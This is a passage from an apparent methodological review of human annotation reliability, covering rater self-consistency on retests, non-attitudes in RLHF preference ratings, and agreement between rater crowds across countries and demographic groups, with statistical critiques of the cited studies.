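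Two of those papers compared different intervals. In one, from 2010, people matched words between sentences and their translations, then repeated the work after a week, two weeks or a month. Their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. In the other, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), raters judged how positive or negative words were, and became less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. Hardly anyone changes their mind about a word's tone in so short a time, so fading memory is the better explanation there. Over a month, either fading memory or a change of mind could explain the drop.

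A third round of ratings would help to separate noise from change. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that if opinions drift gradually and the noise in each round is independent, reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. Suppose neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60, and the first and third at 0.50. Reliability is then $0.36/0.50 = 0.72$, and the remaining loss, from 0.72 to 0.60, is real change. The crowd retests described below had only two rounds, so their figures mix noise with any change of opinion.

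### How often people repeat their answers

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They mainly wanted to compare such ratings with best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least positive of several terms. They also showed workers 180 of the terms twice, and in 37% of the repeats the worker gave a different answer.

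The 37% of repeat answers that differed did so by only 1.27 points on average, so the average change over all repeats was just under half a point on a nine-point scale. This implies an occasion variance of at least $0.37 \times 1.27^2 / 2 = 0.30$. Ratings of a term by different workers had a standard deviation of about 0.81, or a variance of 0.66, so occasion noise made up very roughly half of the disagreement. Averaging the ratings removed nearly all of this noise. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the 20 ratings of each term into two random halves, the two sets of means had a rank correlation of 0.95.

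Abercrombie and colleagues tried harder material, recruiting Americans through Prolific to label 50 items in each of four tasks. The participants judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a phrase referred to something (anaphora). Two weeks later, the researchers asked them to label the same items again. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. The last column of the table shows the rate at which people disagreed with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagreed with each other.

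| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier answer | Share of disagreement from occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

There are good reasons to doubt that these figures are typical. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed strongly, which leaves out the easy cases where nearly everyone gives the same answer twice. This also explains why kappa was only 0.23 within raters and 0.04 between them, because when every item is contested, there are few differences between items for anyone to agree on. The group was also small, at sixteen people, and those who return for a second round may be more careful than those who drop out. If the figures are typical, most apparent disagreement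 about offensive language is people failing to repeat their own ratings. That would be awkward for anyone who wants to preserve every rater's perspective, because a single label would be poor evidence of it.

However, an earlier retest by some of the same researchers, on hate speech and over a similar period, gave almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%. A rater who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85% of the time will match themselves in $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of repeats, so this level of self-agreement doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers are random.

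People are no more consistent when choosing between two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

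The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgements. The difference between 73.9% and 58.6% is expected, but with so few repeats it could easily be chance. Raters could also declare a tie, so in some mismatches the rater may no longer have seen much difference, which is a milder change than reversing a preference.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports apparently much better consistency. Raters judged how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then later judged some pairs again with the texts in reverse order. Every repeat fell within one point of the original. This standard is lenient, since someone picking at random would meet it 52% of the time, and someone who mostly used the middle of the scale would meet it more often. Still, every repeat met it, while agreement between raters was low, with an alpha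 of 0.37 for overall similarity. One would expect this pattern if stable differences between people were the larger source of disagreement.

### Telling subjectivity from ambiguity

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use retests to find out why raters disagree about an item. Their scheme combines agreement between raters with each rater's consistency over time.

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
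|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | Subjective: people hold different, stable views | Straightforward |
| Raters change their own answers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Systematic errors, or a change of values across the population |

The reasoning is plausible because people who find a joke offensive today will probably still find it offensive in two weeks, whereas people who can't tell what a sentence means may guess differently each time. Under this scheme, 40% of the 200 items were straightforward, 36.5% were ambiguous, 14.5% were subjective and 9% were in the category for errors or changed values.

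To check the scheme, two researchers with training in linguistics labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their differences with a third. The labels were not detectably related to the two measures of agreement (p = 0.26). The data also did not support the team's expectation that judgements of offence and sentiment would be more subjective than those about grammar and logic. Abercrombie and colleagues say that their experiments did not validate the scheme.

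The test was too weak to show that the scheme is wrong. Agreement between the two experts was low, with kappas of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Labels that unreliable couldn't have correlated strongly with anything. The items' positions were also uncertain, because each item's self-agreement came from only 16 people. That gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the standard deviation across items was only 16 points. Many items could have landed in another cell if 16 different people had rated them.

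The scheme also has a conceptual problem that more data would not fix, because a retest measures whether an answer is stable but not why. A reader may settle on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and stick to it, which would make the item look subjective. Someone with mixed feelings about a joke may answer differently each time, which would make the item look ambiguous. Finding the reason requires other evidence, such as raters' explanations of their answers.

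### Answers without opinions

Answers may also be unstable because some people had no opinion to begin with. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed this in 1964, after studying Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many seemed to answer almost at random. Their answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as their answers from 1958 did, which would be odd if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. But Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who did have opinions.

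Psychologists who study decisions offer a different account, in which people form a preference when asked for it. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. On this account, people respond to real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the wording and the moment.

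Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training chatbots with reward models. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining preferences without first asking whether the ratings are preferences. They sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each. Developers should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight. They should treat constructed preferences with caution and improve the way they ask for them. When the rating task causes errors, they should fix the task. They should use only genuine preferences, including ones that people have not fully settled, as ordinary training data.

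Unstable constructed preferences and non-attitudes are both included in $e_{irt}$, so an ordinary retest can't distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose a second check, in which the same person rates two wordings of the same request. If the person's ratings are stable for each wording but differ between the two, they are responding to the wording. Neither check would detect a failure of measurement invariance in which each person interprets "helpful" consistently but differently from other people.

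### Similar prompts treated as repeats

The evidence in the paper comes from two existing datasets, neither designed as a retest. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded positions from 1 to 100 without showing the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts once, from 0 to 100, for how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer them.

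Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. Yet according to the paper, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. In PluriHarms the two figures were nearly the same, at 35.7% of all pairs and 36.7% for the median rater.

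The PRISM figures differ so much because they come from different sets of pairs. An appendix describes a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% evidently comes from that pool. In the opening turn of each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt and the person rated every answer. From the published totals, that should produce about 42,000 pairs, close to the size of the pool. If these pairs make up most of the pool, most of the "inconsistencies" are people giving different scores to different answers, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to. That would also explain why the rate stayed between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts had to be. The 56.4% should therefore not be read as the rate at which people contradicted themselves.

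The smaller set is closer to a retest, but the answers were not identical in 70 of its 136 inconsistent pairs. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors caused by the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

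All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points. The 57% is a share of these inconsistencies and does not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, as the authors acknowledge. The classification is also partly circular, because the coders judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar remarks as non-attitudes, but a person who cares whether a chatbot sounds warm might disagree.

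It is also unclear whether any time passed between the ratings. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from one model side by side, and a model limited to 50 words can easily produce the same short answer twice. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice". Few people would type that again on another day and get the identical reply. Four of the nine examples also include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit by chance on an unnumbered slider. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have rated one copy and left the other at 50, which would be an unfinished rating rather than a lack of opinion.

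The PluriHarms comparison involved only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and found that 16.7% of ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. In one case, a person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But raters as a group also scored the two requests differently, at 79.6 and 64.7 on average, so many of them evidently saw a difference. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Pairs that software finds similar may well be two versions that the model wrote to differ in harm, so raters may have been right to look for a difference.

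In the other four pairs, the authors thought one prompt was more harmful, and in about 106 cases raters agreed by a margin of more than 15 points. The overall rate of 35.7% still includes these cases as inconsistencies, and they make up about 44% of the 240 total.

On pairs of prompts that the authors considered equivalent, about one rating in six moved by more than 30 points. On the other pairs, 7.9% of ratings moved clearly in the wrong direction. Some of this inconsistency is surely noise or sensitivity to wording. A follow-up survey by the same team had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) showed differences of 15 points or more.

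### Removing inconsistent raters

The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency here is different again. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and the researchers calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

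The inconsistency measure is based on how much a person's scores spread within a topic, which is a poor indicator of whether they changed their mind. For example, five prompts on one topic might range from nearly harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives all five a 90 has an inconsistency of zero, while one who gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the danger increases gets a much higher figure. Since Li and colleagues built the prompts to vary in harm, raters who notice the differences can be scored as inconsistent.

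The reversals come from a simulation. For each of 150 prompts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the 18.6%. Removing the less consistent half of the raters therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

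Even the 11.3% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which verdicts can easily change with the choice of raters. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, the majority in a random group of five will still reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. The useful benchmark would be the share of verdicts that change when researchers remove a random half of the raters.

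The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a person's mean score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that noise biases the crowd towards permissiveness. Another explanation fits the figures just as well. People who consider nearly everything in a dangerous topic very harmful give it a narrow range of scores, so they count as consistent, while more lenient people draw distinctions within the topic and count as inconsistent. In that case, removing the "inconsistent" half would remove the lenient view.

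Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, although personal characteristics alone explained only about 2% of the variation. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the inconsistency measure, so filtering may not remove any particular social group, but it would still shift the verdicts towards those of stricter raters.

### Objections and replies

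Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless raters don't explain the results, because the inconsistencies varied with content and wording and persisted among people who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed a check, and the remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. This evidence rules out people who paid no attention at all, but not lapses during a task that took 65 minutes on average, or sliders that someone forgot to move.

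They argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because extra parameters can't give absent and constructed opinions the different treatment they need, and because the noise is biased towards permissiveness. The distinction is sound in principle, but the evidence for the bias comes from the doubtful measure of spread. They also argue that averaging many ratings won't remove errors that depend on wording. This is their strongest reply, because a wording effect shared by all raters stays in the mean. The average gap of 15 points between the two reactor prompts could be an example.

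Two other objections are about how much these problems matter. The first is that developers may rely less on human ratings as they train models on tasks with checkable answers. The authors accept this, but note that human judgement remains central to safety training and evaluation. They also concede the second objection, that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice or whether filtering ratings for consistency would produce better reward models.

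Retests cost money. The paper suggests repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. It suggests a full retest, covering 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, only for important datasets. In its example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They say that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to identify unreliable raters, but the results of Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that this is too few. If a person truly agrees with themselves 74% of the time, their consistency measured over 20 repeats has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 16 raters in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, with 200 repeats each, ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, and much of that range was due to chance. Excluding people after 20 repeats would therefore mostly remove those who scored low by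 chance. The 500 repeats in the example would still estimate the consistency of the group as a whole to within about four points.

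## Ratings of the same items in different countries and social groups

The most direct way to test whether people understand "helpful" differently is to ask people from different countries and social groups the same question about the same items. Repeat ratings by the same person can't show this difference, and agreement within one crowd can't show it if everyone in that crowd interprets the word the same way.

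### Agreement between two crowds

Wong and colleagues devised a coefficient for this design, called cross-kappa. It compares every rating of an item by crowd $X$ with every rating of the same item by crowd $Y$, and ignores pairs from within one crowd:

$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between the two crowds about the same item, and $d_e$ is the average when the two ratings come from items picked at random. For categories, a pair of answers scores 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For numbers, the score is the squared difference, and the formula then works out as

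$$\kappa_x = \frac{2\sigma_{XY}}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2}$$

where $\sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between the ratings that one person from each crowd gives to the same items. The last term in the denominator is the gap between the crowds' average ratings. A crowd that rates everything a point higher therefore lowers cross-kappa even if it puts the items in exactly the same order.

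A low cross-kappa can mean that the crowds see the items differently, or only that people inside each crowd disagree so much that nobody could agree well with them. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement within each crowd, $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$, in the manner of Spearman's correction for attenuation:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

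A value of 1 means that raters agree with the other crowd as well as they agree with their own.

In the invented example, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.47 when raters from the same background shared half of the 0.8 variance from personal views. If that background is a country, raters agree at 0.47 within a country and 0.33 across countries, and the normalised figure is $0.33/0.47 = 0.71$. This is also the correlation between the mean ratings of two national crowds of unlimited size.

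### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues applied the method to their International Replication dataset, IRep. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest watched short videos of faces and ticked whichever of 30 emotions they saw, or "unsure". In each city, nearly every video rated had two raters. The dataset contains about 4 million judgements because each of its roughly 127,000 viewings counts as 31, one for every box, ticked or not.

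| Label | Within Mexico City | Within Kuala Lumpur | Within Budapest | Mexico City and Budapest (normalised) | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.19) |
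| Shame | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 (2.15) | 0.21 (2.31) |

When rating sadness, people in Mexico City agree with people in Budapest almost as well as they agree with each other. For contentment, raters within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agree fairly well, but agreement between the two cities is no better than chance. Someone who checked only the agreement within each city would have considered both sets of labels usable and might have merged them.

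Agreement about awe between Mexico City and Budapest is only 0.08, which looks like a cultural gap. But the agreement inside the two cities is just 0.121 and 0.117, so

$$\frac{0.0817}{\sqrt{0.1208 \times 0.1170}} = \frac{0.0817}{0.1189} = 0.69$$

Most of the disagreement about awe is therefore present within each city.

The normalised figure becomes unstable when agreement within a crowd is close to zero. For shame it exceeds 2, which is impossible for a correlation, because the formula divides by the square root of $0.019 \times 0.126$, or 0.05. The awe figure is less unstable, but it would be 0.84 if the true agreement within Mexico City were 0.08 instead of 0.12. Wong and colleagues published no confidence intervals for these values and list calculating them as future work.

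Across the 31 labels, the median normalised figure is 0.86 for Mexico City paired with Budapest, 0.74 for Mexico City with Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48 for Kuala Lumpur with Budapest. Anger, fear and surprise reach at least 0.79 in every pairing. Most of the failures involve Kuala Lumpur. On every label, raters there also agreed with each other more than raters in either of the other cities did.

That combination could come from a local way of reading faces or a local way of working. For instance, the team in Kuala Lumpur might have settled on a rule for when to tick "contemplation". Wong and colleagues mention collusion and oversimplified guidelines as possible reasons for unusually high agreement in a crowd. The published data do not identify individual raters, so outsiders cannot check how many people did the work in each city. No city had a second, separately recruited crowd, which would have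 shown how much two teams from the same place differ.

### More repetitions, from the same source and from others

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, analysed nine datasets that researchers had collected three to five times. For IRep, they added an international crowd to the three city crowds and compared all four on about 1,100 of the videos. Overall agreement was 0.13 in the international crowd and between 0.23 and 0.50 in the city crowds. The variance example predicts such a drop, because two raters from a mixed crowd seldom share a country, so their agreement is closer to the cross-country rate.

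Inel and colleagues write that the international crowd agreed least on almost all emotions, but their table has at least nine exceptions, including anger and pride. They also found that emotion scores correlated weakly between crowds, and attributed this to the raters' diversity. Much of the weakness would have occurred without that diversity, because each video had only two raters per crowd. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two ratings raises reliability from 0.13 to 0.23 in one crowd and from 0.25 to 0.40 in another. Even if those two crowds held identical views, their scores would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.23 \times 0.40} = 0.30$.

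Five of the other datasets compare crowds drawn from the same source. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which concepts were relevant to short news videos. Fifteen people judged each video, and the task ran three times at intervals of at least three months. Agreement among raters was low, from 0.25 to 0.44, but the share of raters who chose each concept correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 between rounds. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 0.91 between two groups of 15 raters. A new crowd from the same platform thus added almost no disagreement beyond that already present within each crowd, although some people may have taken part more than once.

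In 2001, researchers had people rate the similarity of the words in 353 pairs, and almost 20 years later others repeated the task twice on Mechanical Turk. From the figures that Inel and colleagues report, the normalised agreement is 0.99 between the two recent rounds, but 0.84 and 0.81 between the original and each recent round. The recent raters found "Arafat" and "peace", and "Maradona" and "football", much less similar than the original raters had. The platform had also changed, so the passage of time may not explain the whole gap, but it is the obvious explanation for those two pairs.

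### Offensive comments in 21 countries

IRep covers many labels in three places. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected a single judgement, offensiveness, from 4,309 people in 21 countries. They rated 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's toxicity collections on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. The team chose half of the comments mainly because earlier raters had disagreed about their toxicity. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments.

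Raters in some regions found the comments more offensive overall than raters in others. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, reports average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 1.19 for Arab countries, 1.13 for Latin America, and 0.80 for both Oceania and the "Sinosphere", a group that includes China. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions.

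To test whether regions disagree about which comments are worse, and not only about how high to score them, the 2024 paper compares agreement within each region to its cross-replication agreement with everyone else. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 with outsiders. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest gap, with 0.14 inside and 0.10 outside. Raters in the Sinosphere gave low scores but agreed with one another no better than with people elsewhere. On these comments, sharing a region adds at most about four percentage points to the share of variance that two raters have in common. That is small compared with the disagreement between individuals but large relative to their agreement, which for Sub-Saharan Africa falls by more than a quarter when the other rater is an outsider.

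Regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. The standard deviation of the regional verdicts averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for the half chosen because of earlier disagreement about them, and 0.31 for the comments with moral sentiments. One comment about transgender athletes counted as offensive in four regions and inoffensive in the other four. But with as few as three raters per region, a verdict can easily depend on who took part. The eight regions would also typically split about four to four if exactly half the people in each found a comment offensive. The result shows that comments about social groups are divisive, but not how much of the disagreement is between regions.

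After rating the comments, participants answered a 36-statement questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern. Two of them, avoiding harm to others (Care) and avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination (Purity), statistically accounted for part of the regional differences. People who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for Purity the difference was 0.05 points. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger, at 0.27, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). It was less certain because the study had thousands of people but only 21 countries. Davani and colleagues conclude from the non-significant result that individual values matter more than national ones, but that result doesn't show that the national effect is smaller.

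The link with Care could also come from how people use rating scales. Some people favour the high end of any scale, so they would agree more strongly with statements about comforting others and also rate comments as more offensive, whatever their morals. Such habits would also explain why, when the 2024 paper sorted participants into six groups by their moral answers, one group had agreed most with all six kinds of statement and another had agreed least with most of them.

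### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

D3CODE has three raters per region, so it is unclear how many regional disagreements are due to chance. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) estimated this directly in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They collected 1,580 posts for the CREHate dataset and had five people in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label every post as hate or not. They used the majority vote in each country as that country's label.

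Labels matched across all five countries for 56.2% of posts. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues also repeatedly drew two groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality, and found that the majority labels of the two groups matched on 81% of posts. Two countries therefore disagreed on about 21% of posts on average, only about 2 percentage points more than two groups drawn without regard to nationality.

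The comparison with mixed groups somewhat understates the effect of country, because those groups contain national differences too. In the invented example, the mean ratings of two groups of five raters correlate at 0.81 if everyone comes from one country, at 0.71 if each group is a mixture of many countries, and at 0.58 if each group comes from a different country. A second group of five from the same country would have been the ideal baseline.

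Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below that of the random groups, which rules out luck in the choice of raters, but the difference was only seven percentage points. These two countries also had the lowest agreement among their own raters, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.35 against 0.41 to 0.46 elsewhere, so their verdicts were noisier. Given that about 45% of verdicts were "hate", agreement between countries corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.47 for Singapore and South Africa and 0.67 for Australia and Britain. Adjusting the Australia and Britain figure for the extra noise in the other pair would lower it only to about 0.62, so most of the gap remains.

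Differences in recruitment are harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement between countries. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African raters on Prolific, the Americans on Mechanical Turk and the Singaporeans on Tictag. The American and British labels agreed more than those of random groups did, so using different platforms does not always produce disagreement. But Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, and it was the only country where raters were recruited on Tictag.

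Agreement also varied with the source of the posts. Countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from an older dataset with a mainly American outlook, and on 76.2% of those that Lee and colleagues had gathered using local terms from the other four countries. Some of these local posts are hard to judge without local knowledge. For example, a reader who has never heard of the EFF, a South African political party, can hardly judge whether calling it a terrorist organisation is hateful.

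### Preferences between chatbot answers

Multi-country data on chatbots are newer and mostly record preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose the best of four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default reply.

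Preferences varied widely within every country, with a substantial share of people leaning towards each combination of values. However, this spread overstates how much people really differ, because each score is based on few choices. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions in the main analysis, or roughly seven per dimension. Scores from people who picked at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The observed scores also centre on the balanced position. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the requests would show how much of the variation is stable.

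The study also found that agreement between countries can mislead. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers nearly always expressed secular and individualistic values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer. If people in Brazil and France compare two answers with the same outlook, they may agree because neither answer involves the issue on which they differ. Asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of about 2,500 sets of answers, enough to study disagreement on identical items.

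Other recent collections can't be used to compare how different cultures rate the same items. For *CARE* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated how culturally appropriate nine models' answers were on a scale from 1 to 10, but each language has its own questions. The international participants in PRISM mostly wrote their own prompts, and the raters in PluriHarms were all American.

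### How much personal traits explain

Researchers group raters by country and by other traits. People within a country differ so much that the useful measure is how much variance a trait explains once the model also allows for differences between individuals. For the 21-country data, Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance to individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Li and colleagues similarly estimate that personal characteristics explain about 2% of the variance in harm ratings.

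Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance in ratings, which is nearly negligible for predicting one person's rating but not for crowd means. Averaging 30 people from one country reduces the share due to individual raters from 39.5% to 1.3% but leaves the 3.6% unchanged. With more than about 11 raters, the choice of country affects the mean more than the choice of individuals does. The 3.6% covers only differences in the general level of ratings. If people in one country react more strongly to particular comments, that difference is counted in the remaining variance.

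Studies of other traits conflict, partly because many of them wrongly treat ratings by the same person as independent. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a collection in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, about 50 each. A regression without a term for each rater treats 50 ratings by one severe 60-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older people. If differences in severity between raters make up a sixth of the variance, as in the invented example, the standard error for the effect of age is about a third of what it should be.

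Earlier work on POPQUORN had reported effects of gender and age. When Maurer and colleagues added a term for each rater, no trait had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN or in a second dataset on hate speech. Their method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so such effects may still exist. Some combinations of trait and text still had an effect. In POPQUORN, for example, older people's ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words in a comment, while those of the youngest hardly changed.

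Averaging ratings across items can hide differences between groups of raters. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which more conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found African American English more toxic. If each rater's scores were averaged over both kinds of text, politics might seem not to matter, even though a classifier would treat Black users differently depending on which group's labels it was trained on.

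Other analyses do find overall differences. Lee and colleagues compared the majority labels of different groups in CREHate and found significant differences by race, gender, education and country. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports larger differences for sexism in tweets. The odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater, and the odds for raters from Africa were 0.06 times those for the comparison group. However, the tweets themselves accounted for 92% of the variance in the same model, and the paper describes demographic effects as secondary.

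Both findings can be true, because even a fivefold change in the odds is fairly small if tweets differ enormously in how sexist they seem. But the 92% figure is doubtful. If it follows the usual formula for yes-or-no labels, two raters should disagree on only about one tweet in eight, and group majorities on even fewer, yet the majority labels of men and women differed on 26% of tweets. The analysis also gives no separate share for individual raters, so a few unusual raters in a small group could produce a large odds ratio.

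### Measurement invariance

If one country still rated comments as more toxic than another after these problems were solved, it would be unclear whether its people object more to rudeness or understand the question slightly differently. Psychologists treat this as a matter of measurement invariance, the condition that a question has the same relationship to the construct in every group.

For a questionnaire, they write the answer to question $j$ by a person in group $g$ as

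$$X_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's position on the construct, $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau$ is the answer expected when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is error. If $\lambda$ is the same in both groups (metric invariance), researchers can compare how far apart people are within each group. To compare the groups' averages they also need equal values of $\tau$ (scalar invariance). Otherwise, two groups with the same views can have different average scores.

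A question shows differential item functioning if people with the same position on the construct, but from different groups, tend to answer it differently. (In this term, from educational testing, an "item" is a question.) Researchers test for it one question at a time. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compares 4,750 students in an American dataset with 1,016 in South Africa on a 30-question physics test. It uses a model of which skills each student has mastered, tests whether students with the same skills do equally well on a question in both groups, and adjusts for the number of tests. It then describes the size of each difference with Cohen's $h$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct answers:

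$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

Values of $h$ from 0.2 count as moderate and those from 0.5 as high. For example, success rates of 60% and 50% give an $h$ of 0.20. But $h$ compares raw success rates, so if one group knows more physics, $h$ will be large on many questions that work equally well in both places. It is therefore informative only alongside the test that matches students by skill.

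Tasks that depend on language seem most at risk of this kind of variation. In international school tests, *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) finds the least variation between countries in mathematics, more in science, and the most in reading, where translation and cultural context matter more. Judging whether a comment is toxic is more like reading than mathematics because it also depends on language and cultural context.

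### Values, meaning or use of the scale

Crowd ratings reverse the roles. The comments are now the things under measurement, and a whole group of raters serves as the instrument. One can write the log-odds that a rater in group $g$ calls comment $i$ toxic as
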